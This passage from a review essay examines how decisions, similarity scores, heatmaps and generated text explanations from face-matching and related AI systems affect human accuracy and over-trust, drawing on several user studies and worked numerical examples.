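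The paper presents the scores as box plots without stating the group averages, but the published F values, which compare differences between groups with differences within them, allow a calculation of effect size:

η² = (d₁ × F) / (d₁ × F + d₂)

The result, η² (eta squared), is the share of the variation in scores associated with a person's group. The two d values are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and people. For the groups with text, outlines, both or neither, F was 15.41 with d values of 3 and 156, so η² = 46.23/202.23, or 0.23.

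| Groups compared | Predicting the model: p | η² | "Appropriate trust": p | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation and four picture-only types | .07 | 0.04 | < .0001 | 0.19 |
| No explanation, text, outlines, both | < .001 | 0.23 | < .0001 | 0.25 |

An effect of 0.23 is large for a study of this kind. The maps in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues had an effect of 0.06. People who read the text, with or without outlines, predicted the model better than people with no explanation. Those with text and outlines also did better than those with outlines alone. The paper recommends combining the two but reports no reliable advantage over text alone.

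No picture-only format reliably improved prediction, but a p-value of .07 does not show that pictures are useless. The researchers designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

The outlines did improve what the paper calls appropriate trust. Participants earned a point for giving the same answer to "What emotion is shown?" and "What will the model predict?" when the model got a face right, or different answers when it got the face wrong. This rewards participants who can tell when the model will fail, but it can also reward confusion. If a face shows fear and the model predicts surprise, a participant who answers "sadness" and "anger" gets both questions wrong but still earns the point. Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction showed no differences between groups, much as in the study by Kares and colleagues.

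The paper does not discuss the possibility that the text succeeded partly by hinting at the model's answer. One network chose the emotion, and a second network then named the facial actions, using the first network's scores for each emotion as part of its input. The list of actions therefore depended partly on the answer that participants were trying to predict, and participants could see the list during the test. If the model mistook a grimace for happiness, the text might have mentioned raised lip corners, and a reader could have guessed "happiness" without learning anything about how the model works.

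The list also could not have been the reason for the model's choice, because the two networks ran in an order that put the choice first. It was closer to a restatement of the result in familiar words.

### Why the benefit may not carry over to identity

Words describe facial actions well. The list of actions in the expression study comes from the Facial Action Coding System, which defines each movement by the muscles involved. "Nose wrinkled" has an agreed meaning, a reader can check it by looking at the face, and most people associate it with disgust. A picture is vaguer here, since an outline around an eyebrow does not show whether the brow went up or down. Nahulanthran and colleagues note this imbalance and plan to try animated pictures.

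Identity has no standard catalogue of features comparable to the facial actions used to describe emotions. A handful of facial actions can narrow seven emotions down to one or two, but "straight nose, oval face" fits a vast number of people. An explanation of face verification also has to compare two faces. Readers may disagree about whether two noses are "similar", and they have no standard reference to check.

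Explanations of face matching are also harder to link to the system's output than explanations of expression recognition. An expression model outputs emotions, which people already connect with particular movements. A lay reader can't use everyday knowledge to infer from "similar noses" that the matcher's score will be above 0.40, even if the noses are similar.

Written explanations might help an officer predict a matcher's decisions if they described the photographs instead of the person. "Turned far to the side", "blurred" and "taken ten years apart" have fairly clear meanings, and each describes something that can lower the score for two photographs of the same person. Notes can also mention blur, which a saliency map cannot show. To test such notes, a study could give one group of officers 20 pairs with the notes and the matcher's decisions, and another group the same pairs and decisions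 without the notes. Both groups would then predict the matcher's decisions on new pairs without notes. If the first group did better, they would have learned something about the matcher from the notes.

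## What the system's decision and score do to users before any explanation is added

People change their answers when they see just the word "match" or "mismatch". Researchers therefore have to compare the effect of any explanation with the effect of the decision alone.

Anyone testing explanations also needs to know how the similarity score affects users. The score is the most basic explanation a matcher can give, since it shows how close the decision was but not which parts of the faces mattered. It is certain to be faithful, because the matcher makes its decision by comparing that number with a threshold. If users make poor use of the score, the reason can't be that it misrepresents how the matcher decided.

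### People improve but stay below the matcher

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, measured the effect of the bare decision in five experiments with 608 adults in the UK. They preregistered the hypotheses and methods for all five. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces unaided, then another 84 with a line such as "Computer says: same" on the screen. For a control group, the line said the computer was offline.

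A real matcher had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers had to introduce errors, usually by reversing its decisions on the pairs closest to its threshold.

| What participants saw | Matcher alone | People alone | People with the matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Decision and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Decision, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
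| Decision, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Decision, low accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Decision, low accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Decision, with errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Decision, with errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The accurate matchers raised people's accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The control groups hardly changed, so practice does not explain the gain. If a study compared unaided people with people who saw both a decision and a map, researchers could easily attribute the whole gain to the map.

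Every group with an accurate matcher still did worse than the matcher alone. In the first row of the table, participants made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the matcher made only two, so at least 12 of the participants' mistakes must have come from overruling a correct decision. They overruled it even though the researchers had told them how accurate the matcher was.

An explanation could therefore raise accuracy a lot merely by being persuasive. If it had made these participants agree with every decision, their accuracy would have risen by another 14 points without their learning anything about the faces, and they would have accepted both of the system's errors.

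The inaccurate matcher did no measurable harm, even when participants had heard only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock suggest that participants noticed its mistakes on pairs they could judge for themselves. That is possible when a matcher is wrong on 38 of 84 pairs, but an officer whose matcher is wrong once in a thousand pairs has almost no chance to learn from the matcher's mistakes.

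### Wrong decisions affect easy pairs too

Telling people to ignore the decision does not remove its influence. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) tested this in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* with labels from a fictitious matcher. The labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on 20%. According to Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants did better on correctly labelled pairs whether they were told to use the labels or ignore them. Researchers therefore do not get an unaided baseline by leaving the decision on the screen and asking participants to ignore it.

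Fysh and Bindemann also gave some participants a round in which every label was correct and they got feedback on their answers. These participants then relied more on the labels and made more errors when labels were wrong. A short practice session with an error-free matcher could have the same effect in a study of explanations.

Fysh and Bindemann did not measure their participants' unaided performance, so their results don't show how much harm a wrong label does compared with no label. The last experiment by Carragher and Hancock allows that comparison. One version of the matcher erred on pairs that between 89% and 99% of people had judged correctly without help. Another erred on the pairs that people found hardest. The researchers expected participants to outperform the matcher by catching its obvious errors, but participants did not. Wrong labels reduced accuracy on both the easy and the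 hard pairs. Other participants saw the same pairs with a correct label or none, so the difficulty of the pairs cannot explain the fall.

In a 2024 study of trust by Carragher and colleagues, 160 Americans judged 40 face pairs on their own and 40 with a matcher's decisions on screen. The matcher was right on 95% of the pairs. On those it got wrong, participants were right about 78% of the time on their own and only about 56% of the time when they saw its decision. These figures come from just four pairs, two in each half of the test.

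### Stating the matcher's accuracy

Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments using FaceNet, an openly available neural network that made real errors. It judged 200 pairs of photographs, half from a Glasgow database of white faces and half from a database of Arab faces. It returned an error message instead of a decision for two pairs and was right on about 93% of the rest. All the faces were male. The two photographs in each pair were taken only minutes apart, which makes the task easier than checking a face against an old passport picture.

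In the first experiment, 94 people, mostly students in Germany, judged four blocks of 48 face pairs. They saw a matcher's decisions in all but one block. The matcher was described as 95% accurate in one of these three blocks, 70% accurate in another and of unknown accuracy in the third, but it was the same matcher each time.

People did better with the matcher's decisions than without them when its stated accuracy was 95% or unknown. With a stated accuracy of 70%, the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = .056). The three conditions with decisions did not differ reliably from one another.

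The published odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer between conditions, allow a rough estimate for a typical participant and pair:

| Stated accuracy | Correct answers when the matcher was right | Correct answers when the matcher was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

The estimates suggest that a high stated accuracy made people more willing to accept errors. The evidence is mixed, because stated accuracy changed the effect of a wrong decision in the statistical model, but direct comparisons between the conditions showed no reliable difference.

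There is little evidence that telling users the matcher's accuracy helps. Carragher and Hancock also found that participants improved by almost the same amount whether or not they knew the matcher was 92.9% accurate. This is disappointing for employers who hope that publishing the error rate will stop officers from overruling a good matcher.

On pairs where the matcher was wrong, participants scored 19.3% lower than the unaided average for all pairs, but the matcher's decision may not explain the whole gap. Eleven of FaceNet's 14 errors were on Arab faces, and 88% of the participants were white. People tend to be worse at matching faces of another ethnicity, so these pairs may have been harder for them anyway. Participants also saw the same pairs without a decision in the control block, so the paper could have compared their scores on those pairs directly.

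Beating the matcher also doesn't by itself show that participants worked well with it. Forty participants did so when its accuracy was unknown, but 30 did so in the block without any matcher decisions, so many of those 40 may simply have been good at matching faces.

### When mismatches are rare

Impostors are much rarer in real use than mismatched pairs are in most experiments. In the second experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs in which mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5%. The participants did not know these proportions, and the matcher was wrong on three pairs in each block.

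Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the blocks, but response bias did. Participants clearly leaned towards answering "match" in the two blocks where mismatches were rare.

The block with 5% mismatches contained only two mismatches, and the system's decision was wrong for one of them. If either was unusually difficult, it could have determined the result for impostors. The blocks also used different faces, so their difficulty may have varied.

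In the same block, someone who answered "match" every time would have scored 95%, compared with 92.5% for the matcher. The 29 people who beat the matcher there may therefore have done little more than answer "match" for most pairs. In the block with equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, where always answering "match" would have scored 50%, only 13 people beat the matcher.

### Adding a score to the decision

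The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues comes closest to a test of an explanation. Seventy-five people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half the pairs they saw only the system's decision, and for the other half they also saw a similarity score as a percentage. They answered on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match", which recorded their own decision and how certain they were.

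The score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer in 80 pairs. Accuracy was 29.2% lower when the matcher was wrong, though those pairs may also have been harder for people to judge.

The small benefit came entirely from pairs that the matcher got right, where the score raised the odds of a correct answer by 36%. On pairs the matcher got wrong, the published figures imply that the score lowered the odds by about 27%, though this could be chance (p = .102). Judging by the p-value, the true effect on these pairs could be anything from a halving of the odds to a very slight increase, so the score is unlikely to have helped people much to catch the matcher's errors.

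The system's decision was wrong for only 12 of the 160 pairs, and each participant saw six of these with a score and six without. Each condition therefore produced 450 answers to wrong decisions, but those answers covered only 12 pairs. Recruiting more people would show more precisely how people respond to these pairs, but not how they respond to a matcher's errors in general. For a typical participant and pair without a score, the published range for the effect of a wrong decision corresponds to between about 44% and 85% correct answers.

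People chose "definite" more often when they saw the score, and the increase was about the same whether the matcher was right or wrong. But at the end of each block, they did not report more confidence or rate the matcher as more useful, so a study that relied on those ratings would have missed the effect.

The scores could have warned participants about errors, because scores for wrong decisions clustered near the cut-off. But participants may have found the scale hard to read. Kokje and colleagues calculated similarity by subtracting FaceNet's distance measure from 1, which put the cut-off at 60%. A pair could therefore be "55% similar" and still be labelled a "mismatch". The paper does not mention explaining the cut-off to participants.

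In their experiment with scores, Carragher and Hancock explained the score scale to participants, who knew that the threshold was 0.50. The two wrong decisions in each set had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any correct decision. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points with the score and 8.0 without it, but this difference was not statistically reliable. A clearer scale may help a little, but this experiment cannot confirm it.

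Even perfect use of a score might not raise accuracy by much. In an invented example, a matcher judges 100 pairs:

| Similarity score | Pairs | Matcher's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the threshold | 80 | 2 |
| Near the threshold | 20 | 5 |

An officer who always follows the matcher gets 93 pairs right. If she follows it only on the 80 clear pairs and judges the other 20 herself, she must get more than 15 of those 20 right to do better. That may be difficult, because Carragher and Hancock found that people and the matcher tended to do worse on the same pairs. She can use the score to see which of the matcher's decisions are less certain, but it does not improve her ability to compare faces.

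### Showing the score without the decision

A score may influence people differently when it is shown without the matcher's decision. Mueller and colleagues tested this with two groups of Londoners and 160 face pairs, 10% of them mismatches. Participants judged each pair unaided, then again with information from the matcher. One group of 54 saw only the similarity score, after the researchers had explained its threshold of 0.5. The other group, the 56 people mentioned earlier, saw only the decision.

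Both formats improved people's ability to tell matching from mismatched pairs by nearly the same amount. But the group that saw only decisions was more inclined to answer "match", which makes it easier for an impostor to get through.

For match pairs, higher scores also raised participants' confidence more, with a correlation of 0.68 between the score and the change in confidence. A score of 0.95 made them much surer of a match, while a score of 0.52 had little effect. In the group that saw only decisions, confidence shifted by about the same amount for high-scoring and low-scoring pairs, so that group was too sure about the pairs on which the matcher was least certain.

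Mueller and colleagues recommend always giving users information about the score. Their results support the idea that this makes users' confidence more appropriate. But their matcher made no errors, so the results cannot show whether a score protects people from wrong decisions.

The score may also have reduced a bias that people would have had anyway, rather than the decision creating one. The researchers tested a third group of 111 people who knew nothing about a matcher. When people answered without help, this group leaned towards "match" about as much as the group that had been seeing decisions. The researchers also ran the decision and score groups as separate, consecutive experiments, so they did not assign people to a format at random.

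Kokje and colleagues suggest a reason why a score may affect users differently when it appears alone than when it appears beside a decision. A user who sees only a score has to decide whether it is high enough for a match, so she has to think about how far it is from the threshold. If the screen already says "match", she has her answer and can either treat a score of "72%" as support for it or ignore the score.

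This is plausible but not yet established, because the experiments differed in more than the display. The London participants knew the threshold and the matcher's accuracy and had already given their own answer, while none of this was true of Kokje's participants. A fair test would randomly assign people to see the decision, the score or both, and would include enough wrong decisions to compare.

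Ng's 2024 thesis is among the less encouraging results. It found that dissimilarity scores did not calibrate users' trust when the label was wrong. Users may be unable to spot the matcher's errors even when the score accurately shows how close its decision was.

### Why trusting people gained more

In Carragher and colleagues' study of 160 people, those who trusted the matcher benefited more from it, as would be expected if people often overrule correct decisions. Before the aided half of the test, 130 participants said they trusted the matcher to help them and 30 said they did not. The median improvement was 10 percentage points for those who trusted it and 6.25 for those who did not. Neither group's average accuracy reached the matcher's 95%.

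People who trusted the matcher were also worse at catching its errors. On the two pairs it got wrong, they answered an average of 1.06 correctly, compared with 1.33 for those who did not trust it. Without help, the two groups had scored almost equally on such pairs. This analysis was exploratory and used very few pairs (p = .044), so its result is less certain than the main one.

Both results can follow from the same habit of agreeing with the matcher. It was right on 38 of the 40 pairs, so agreeing more often helped on many pairs and could do harm on only two. With a worse matcher, the same habit could lower accuracy. Suppose trusting people judge 94% of pairs correctly when the matcher is right and 53% when it is wrong, while distrustful people judge 91% and 67% correctly. The two figures for wrong decisions come from the study, and the other two are invented:

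| Matcher's accuracy | Trusting people | Distrustful people |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.0% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| 60% | 77.6% | 81.4% |

In this example, trusting the matcher helps only when its accuracy is above about 82%. At low accuracy, trust would probably do less harm in practice than in the example, because people in the earlier experiments did not follow a poor matcher blindly. But even at 95% accuracy, trusting people in the example accept more of the matcher's errors, and each error could let an impostor through at a border.

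The study also does not show that raising people's trust would improve their results. The researchers measured trust but did not change it, and people who trust a matcher may differ in other ways. Averaged over both halves of the test, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the distrustful people must have started slightly ahead and had less room to improve. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference in improvement, because trust relative to self-confidence also correlated (0.32) with how much of the possible improvement each person achieved. Mueller and colleagues found no such link with general attitudes to AI.

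Fifteen of the 160 participants scored 100% with the matcher's help, accepting all its correct decisions and correcting both its errors. They had averaged 86% on their own, compared with 82% for the whole sample. Another eight participants also corrected both errors but overruled two correct decisions, so they scored 95%, the same as eight participants who had accepted all the matcher's decisions.

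## Adding maps or text to the decision, and how over-trust shows

In the experiments that showed people only the matcher's decision, seeing "match" or "mismatch" from an accurate matcher raised their accuracy by several points. Adding a map or a paragraph of text has to improve on that, ideally by helping people reject the matcher's wrong decisions while still accepting the correct ones. Over-trust occurs when people accept more of the wrong decisions because the explanation makes those decisions look well founded.

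### One small experiment on face verification

Direct evidence is scarce. None of the papers on generated text discussed earlier asked people to verify faces both with and without the text. For maps, the closest to a direct test is a 21-person study in *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023).

The paper introduces a matcher that divides each photograph into 64 patches and compares the patches of one face with those of the other, so a program can draw links between the patches. An older system, DeepFace-EMD, also compares patches. The usual matcher, which the paper calls a Siamese network, compares only two whole-face vectors. People who used explanations from either patch-based system scored substantially higher at face verification than people who used the Siamese network. The paper claims to be the first to report that visual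 explanations make users more accurate at this task.

The result is encouraging but weak. If each person used only one system, there were about seven people per group, and one or two people with a natural talent for matching faces could have determined the result. The study also compared users of different matchers, rather than users of the same matcher with and without a map. The new matcher was more accurate than the Siamese network, by about one point on ordinary photographs and two on masked faces. If participants saw the systems' decisions, some may have done better because they got better advice.

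### A map beside a decision about fake faces

A much larger experiment used a different task. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2023), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues had 1,560 people judge whether a single face was a real photograph or computer-generated. There was no second face to compare, and people did barely better than chance, so we can learn little about face verification from the scores. But the design is useful because it separates the effect of a decision from the effect of a map.

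In the main experiment, 1,260 people each judged 18 faces alone and then 18 others with help from an AI detector. Some saw its decision, some saw a map of the areas its network had responded to most, and some saw both.

| What people saw | Accuracy | p, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 56% | |
| Decision only | 59% | .011 |
| Map only | 56% | .315 |
| Decision and map | 56% | .369 |

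With the better of two detectors, people shown only the decision scored 61%. Adding the map seems to have cancelled the benefit of the decision. Boyd and colleagues compared each kind of help only with the same people's unaided scores, but each kind had about 420 users, so the three-point gap between "decision only" and "decision and map" is probably more than chance.

People generally agreed with the detector more often when they also saw the map. Boyd and colleagues think the map made people more confident in the detector, which then misled them because it was so often wrong. This explanation fits the weaker detector, which was right only half the time, better than the other, which was right 60% of the time. Anyone who always followed the better detector would have scored 60%, above the 56% that people scored with the map. Agreeing with it more often could have lowered their accuracy only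 if the extra agreement fell mainly on its wrong decisions. The paper does not report agreement separately for right and wrong decisions, so we can't tell whether it did.

The better detector's maps also looked more like the areas that people had marked as suspicious on their own. This made the maps more plausible, but people who saw them did no better.

Every group in the study had an average score below 67%, which someone could have scored by answering "synthetic" every time, since two-thirds of the faces were synthetic. Boyd and colleagues suggest that maps may help more in other tasks, because people already notice odd features in a face without being shown where to look.

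### Heatmaps for matching hotel rooms

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a task that involves comparing two images, though of hotel rooms rather than faces. Their participants used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts identify where photographs in human-trafficking cases were taken. The user submits a picture of a room and gets a ranked list of similar rooms, so the task is more like searching a list of candidate faces than checking one pair.

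The team recruited 54 people on a college campus and gave half of them a button that showed a heatmap of the areas contributing most to the similarity between two rooms. Everyone did two easy searches and two hard ones, then submitted a list of likely hotels. A participant scored 1 for putting the right hotel first, 0.5 for second, and 0 for leaving it out.

| | No heatmap | Heatmap available |
|---|---|---|
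| Score on easy searches | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Score on hard searches | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Confidence on hard searches (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| Time on hard searches | 162 seconds | 180 seconds |

The heatmap had no statistically reliable effect on any of these. But the study was small, and the published margins of error are consistent with a true effect on the hard searches anywhere from a loss of about 0.1 to a gain of about 0.2. The results therefore don't show that the heatmaps were useless.

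Seven of the 27 people with the button never pressed it, and Wazzan and colleagues left them out of the analysis, along with two people who had skipped most of the tasks. Leaving out the seven is reasonable for testing whether heatmaps help those who look at them, but it undoes some of the random assignment, because people who ignore a heatmap may be more hurried than the rest or better at the task. The results also don't cover officers who never press the button, and an employer who buys such a system will have some of them.

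The researchers also divided participants by AI literacy, which they judged from each person's written account of how reverse image search works. On the hard searches, the 21 people with high literacy did better than the 24 with low literacy (p = .002), whether or not they had the heatmap. They also opened it about half as often (4.2 times per session, compared with 7.9). Within the high-literacy group, people with the heatmap were less confident than those without it (a median of 3, compared with 4) but no less accurate. Among people with low literacy, the median score was 0.75 with the heatmap and 0.37 without it, but only nine of them had the heatmap and the difference could easily be chance (p = .84).

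Three of the ten high-literacy participants who saw the heatmap said they used it to confirm what they already thought. Because the heatmap is drawn from the similarities between the two pictures, it will nearly always show something they can take as confirmation.

### Were the accepted hints right?

In *I think you need help! Here's why*, Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues (2024) found that people who received explanations showed more trust and accepted more advice. Participants played a computer game in which they moved a dot across a grid while avoiding enemies, and a camera read their facial expressions. When a player looked upset or surprised for about two seconds, the program offered a hint. Players who accepted it saw the enemies' next moves and a recommended move, which they could follow or ignore.

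Ten of the 20 players watched a five-minute video about the expressions that triggered hints, and could check the program's reading of their own face at any time. The other ten got no explanation. The group given explanations triggered about four times as many hints, accepted and followed them more often, and rated their trust in the system higher. They also had fewer collisions, an average of 0.32 compared with 0.99.

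It is less clear whether they were right to accept the hints. The paper does not report how many of the recommended moves were good, or whether players rejected the bad ones. Fewer collisions suggest that many hints were useful, as one would expect from a program that reveals moves the player cannot predict. But the two groups did not differ reliably in final scores or in how often they finished the game, perhaps because dodging enemies used up fuel. If nearly all the hints were sound, the extra trust was deserved, and testing for over-trust would require an experiment that also includes bad hints.

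The explanation also gave players a kind of control that an officer does not have. Once they knew that a disgusted face produced a hint, they could make that face whenever they wanted help. Even an officer who understands a matcher perfectly can't make it give her a better decision about a traveller.

### How a reasonable explanation supports a wrong match

Over-trust does not need an inaccurate map or an officer who is careless. It can happen like this:

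1. The matcher accepts photographs of two different people because parts of their faces look alike.
2. The map marks those parts.
3. The officer compares the marked parts and sees that they do look alike.
4. She takes this as evidence that the photographs show one person, although it only accounts for the high score.
5. She stops before she reaches the parts where the faces differ.

Lu and colleagues show maps of this kind for two real false matches. The maps mark the nose and mouth as similar, much as a reader would expect for a correct match, but in weaker colours than the correct matches shown beside them. The weaker colours might serve as a warning when maps are shown side by side, but an officer who sees one pair at a time has nothing to compare them with. The difference also disappears if the software stretches every map to the full range of colours.

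Text can do the same, and it can also explain differences away. The Ovis text described earlier, from *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, correctly listed features that two different people shared, then added that minor differences in lighting and image quality did not significantly affect the assessment. An officer who had noticed a difference would see a reason on the screen to dismiss it. Some of the texts described earlier contain invented facial details, which give her even less to judge by.

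Suppose a man hands over his cousin's passport and the system wrongly declares a match, with a score just above the threshold. If one in ten "match" decisions this close to the threshold is wrong, the officer should be 90% sure of a match before she looks at the faces. She then notices that the man's earlobes hang free, while those in the photograph seem to be attached.

| On the screen | What she may think | How sure the screen should make her |
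|---|---|---|
| "Match" | The system is usually right, but the ears bother me. | 90% |
| "Match" and a map with orange eyes and nose | The eyes and nose do look the same. The ears can't matter much. | 90.5% |
| "Match" and a text: "The eyes, nose and jaw agree. Minor differences are due to lighting." | That explains the ears. | 90% |

The second figure assumes that a map with orange eyes and nose appears for 95% of correct matches and 90% of false ones. Seeing the map then raises her odds from 9:1 to 9.5:1 (9 × 95/90), or 90.5%. The third figure assumes that the software writes a paragraph like this after every "match", so seeing it gives her no new information. If either screen makes her feel 99% sure, most of that increase is over-trust.

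The difference in the ears should count for much more than the map. If a visible difference like this appears in 5% of pairs that show one person and 50% of pairs that show two, it would cut the odds that these photos show one person from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%, and she should ask for another document. She might have done so if she had seen only the decision, but the map and the text both gave her reasons not to.

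Over-trust is probably most likely with lookalike pairs like this one, because they are the hardest to judge by eye. In experiments where the system gave its suggestion without an explanation, *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) found that harder pairs made people less accurate and less able to tell whether the suggestion was right.

### Reasons attached to wrong advice

The best recent evidence on written explanations comes from tasks without faces. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short descriptions of real individuals. Half judged whether a student would pass a class, and half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also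 read explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The explanations made no reliable difference to accuracy (p = .44), but they affected how often people followed the predictions (p = .03). Only the neutral texts clearly increased agreement compared with the prediction alone, although Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive texts to have more influence. Agreement seemed to fall with the most extreme texts, perhaps because people found them overdone. Removing persuasive language from an explanation therefore does not remove the risk of over-trust.

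Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. This was an exploratory finding, made after the main tests, but it would help to explain why accuracy stayed flat. If the system is right on 70% of cases and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. For accuracy to stay the same, agreement with wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as agreement with correct ones. However, an experiment of this size could easily miss a 2-point gain, so the flat result does not prove that the texts skewed agreement that far towards wrong predictions.

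People also took longer to decide after the extremely persuasive texts. Each text appeared word by word, and timing started only once all of it was on the screen, so the measured times leave out most of the reading. For an officer with a queue, the actual delay would be longer.

Confidence can rise even when accuracy does not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first solved visual logic puzzles alone. They could then revise their answers after seeing the answer of an AI system they knew to be right about 76% of the time, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a written rationale. Accuracy improved when they saw the system's answer but did not improve further when they saw the explanation, while confidence rose only with the explanation. The explanation always came last, so part of that rise may have come from looking at the same puzzle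 a third time. Still, an officer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will ask for a second opinion less often.

Two older studies had similar results. Boyd and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), who found that deliberately deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. An officer who reads the reasons given for a false match is in much the same position as someone reading a deceptive explanation, even though nobody intended to deceive the officer.

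These results leave open whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. A placebo explanation could test this. For example, an officer might see the sentence "The system compared the main features of both faces", which is true of every pair and so gives her no information about this one. If she agreed with the matcher as often as she does when given real reasons, the content of those reasons would have little effect. Neither Boyd and colleagues nor Marusich and colleagues included a placebo group. The neutral texts succeeded without persuasive language, but they still contained reasons.

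### What the proposed remedies achieve

One popular remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. An officer who has already written "mismatch, because of the ears" may find it harder to dismiss that difference later. The puzzle study suggests this remedy may have limits, since all its participants answered alone first and the explanations still raised their confidence without raising their accuracy. But the study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show whether answering first gave any protection.

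In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues apply a related idea to faces in three preregistered experiments designed to reduce over-reliance. Users see advice when they ask for it, rather than beside the photographs from the start. This gives them a chance to compare the faces themselves, although someone in a hurry can ask for the advice straight away.

Deciding first might also lead officers to reject more correct advice, because they could become attached to their first answer. Berger and colleagues found that people already reject most of the correct advice that contradicts them.

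Showing uncertainty has somewhat better support. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by three of them in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. They also describe a test by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) of several ways to guide people's use of language models, including disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty. Some of these reduced over-reliance but also made people slower. The results in face matching are more modest. The similarity score that Kokje and colleagues displayed helped people only on pairs the matcher had judged correctly.

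A cruder way to convey uncertainty is to state how often the system is right. Boyd and colleagues tried this in a follow-up on synthetic faces, with 50 people in each group, and lied to half of them:

| Detector's real accuracy | Accuracy people were told | People's accuracy | Agreement with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| 60% | 90% | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
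| 90% | 90% | 65.2% | 65.4% |

People given the higher figure agreed with both detectors 3 or 4 points more, whether or not the figure was true, but differences of that size between groups of 50 could be chance. The people in the last row had an excellent detector and knew it was excellent, yet they went against it a third of the time. They would have scored 90% if they had always followed it, so making them more sceptical would have been the wrong remedy.

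Another proposal is to present the evidence for both answers, such as one paragraph arguing for "match" and one for "mismatch". The fusion experiment in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, described earlier, did something similar but used a third model as the judge instead of a person. When the other two models disagreed sharply, for example with scores of 0.95 and 0.00, the third usually favoured the lower score. An officer who reacted the same way would stop more impostors but also turn away more honest travellers. Two paragraphs also help only if the better-argued one tends to be correct. If a language model can write equally convincing arguments for either answer, they would give the officer more to read without helping her decide.

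Incentives could also matter, since an online participant loses nothing by agreeing with a wrong answer. Boyd and colleagues paid everyone $4.50, Marusich and colleagues paid $5, and Wazzan and colleagues gave each participant a $5 gift card. None of them varied the payment, so their results cannot show whether people would have checked more carefully if their pay had depended on their answers. A bonus for every correct answer might not reduce over-reliance, because with a very accurate matcher the easiest way to earn it is to agree every time. The bonus would have to reward catching the matcher's errors in particular.

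The same remedy can be excellent for one system and harmful for another. Suppose it leads people to catch 30 in every 100 errors that they would otherwise have accepted, but also to overrule one more in every 100 correct decisions. Over 10,000 cases, the invented figures work out as follows:

| System is right on | Extra errors caught | Extra correct decisions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of cases | 750 | 75 |
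| 99.9% of cases | 3 | about 100 |

Most laboratory studies of over-reliance use systems closer to the first row, while a good passport matcher belongs in the second. The border agency must decide whether catching three impostors justifies wrongly delaying a hundred travellers, and it should know that it is making this trade-off.

### When an explanation makes an error easy to spot

However, there is a good argument that explanations could reduce over-trust. People may accept advice unchecked because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort, and an explanation can reduce that effort.

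If a matcher is wrong once in every thousand "match" decisions, and an officer spots half of its errors when she checks, she has to check 2,000 decisions on average to catch one error. At ten seconds each, that takes more than five and a half hours, and she would be unlikely to keep it up. If an explanation cut each check to two seconds, she would need just over an hour.

Wazzan and colleagues give an example of an explanation that could work like this. Their heatmap for two rooms in different hotels highlighted the decorative scarves across the beds. A closer look showed that the scarves had different striped patterns, so the heatmap pointed to the evidence against the match. One participant reported using the heatmap when it was unclear why an image had ranked so high. The same heatmap could serve both that person, who was looking for a mistake, and the three who wanted to confirm their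 first impression.

Noses, however, are not as easy to compare as stripes. Two strangers' noses may look alike even after repeated inspection, so a map that highlights the nose saves the officer no work. Explanations of face matching are easier to check when they concern the photographs, as in the earlier case of a second person in the picture. An officer can also see at a glance that most of the orange on a map lies on a pair of sunglasses.

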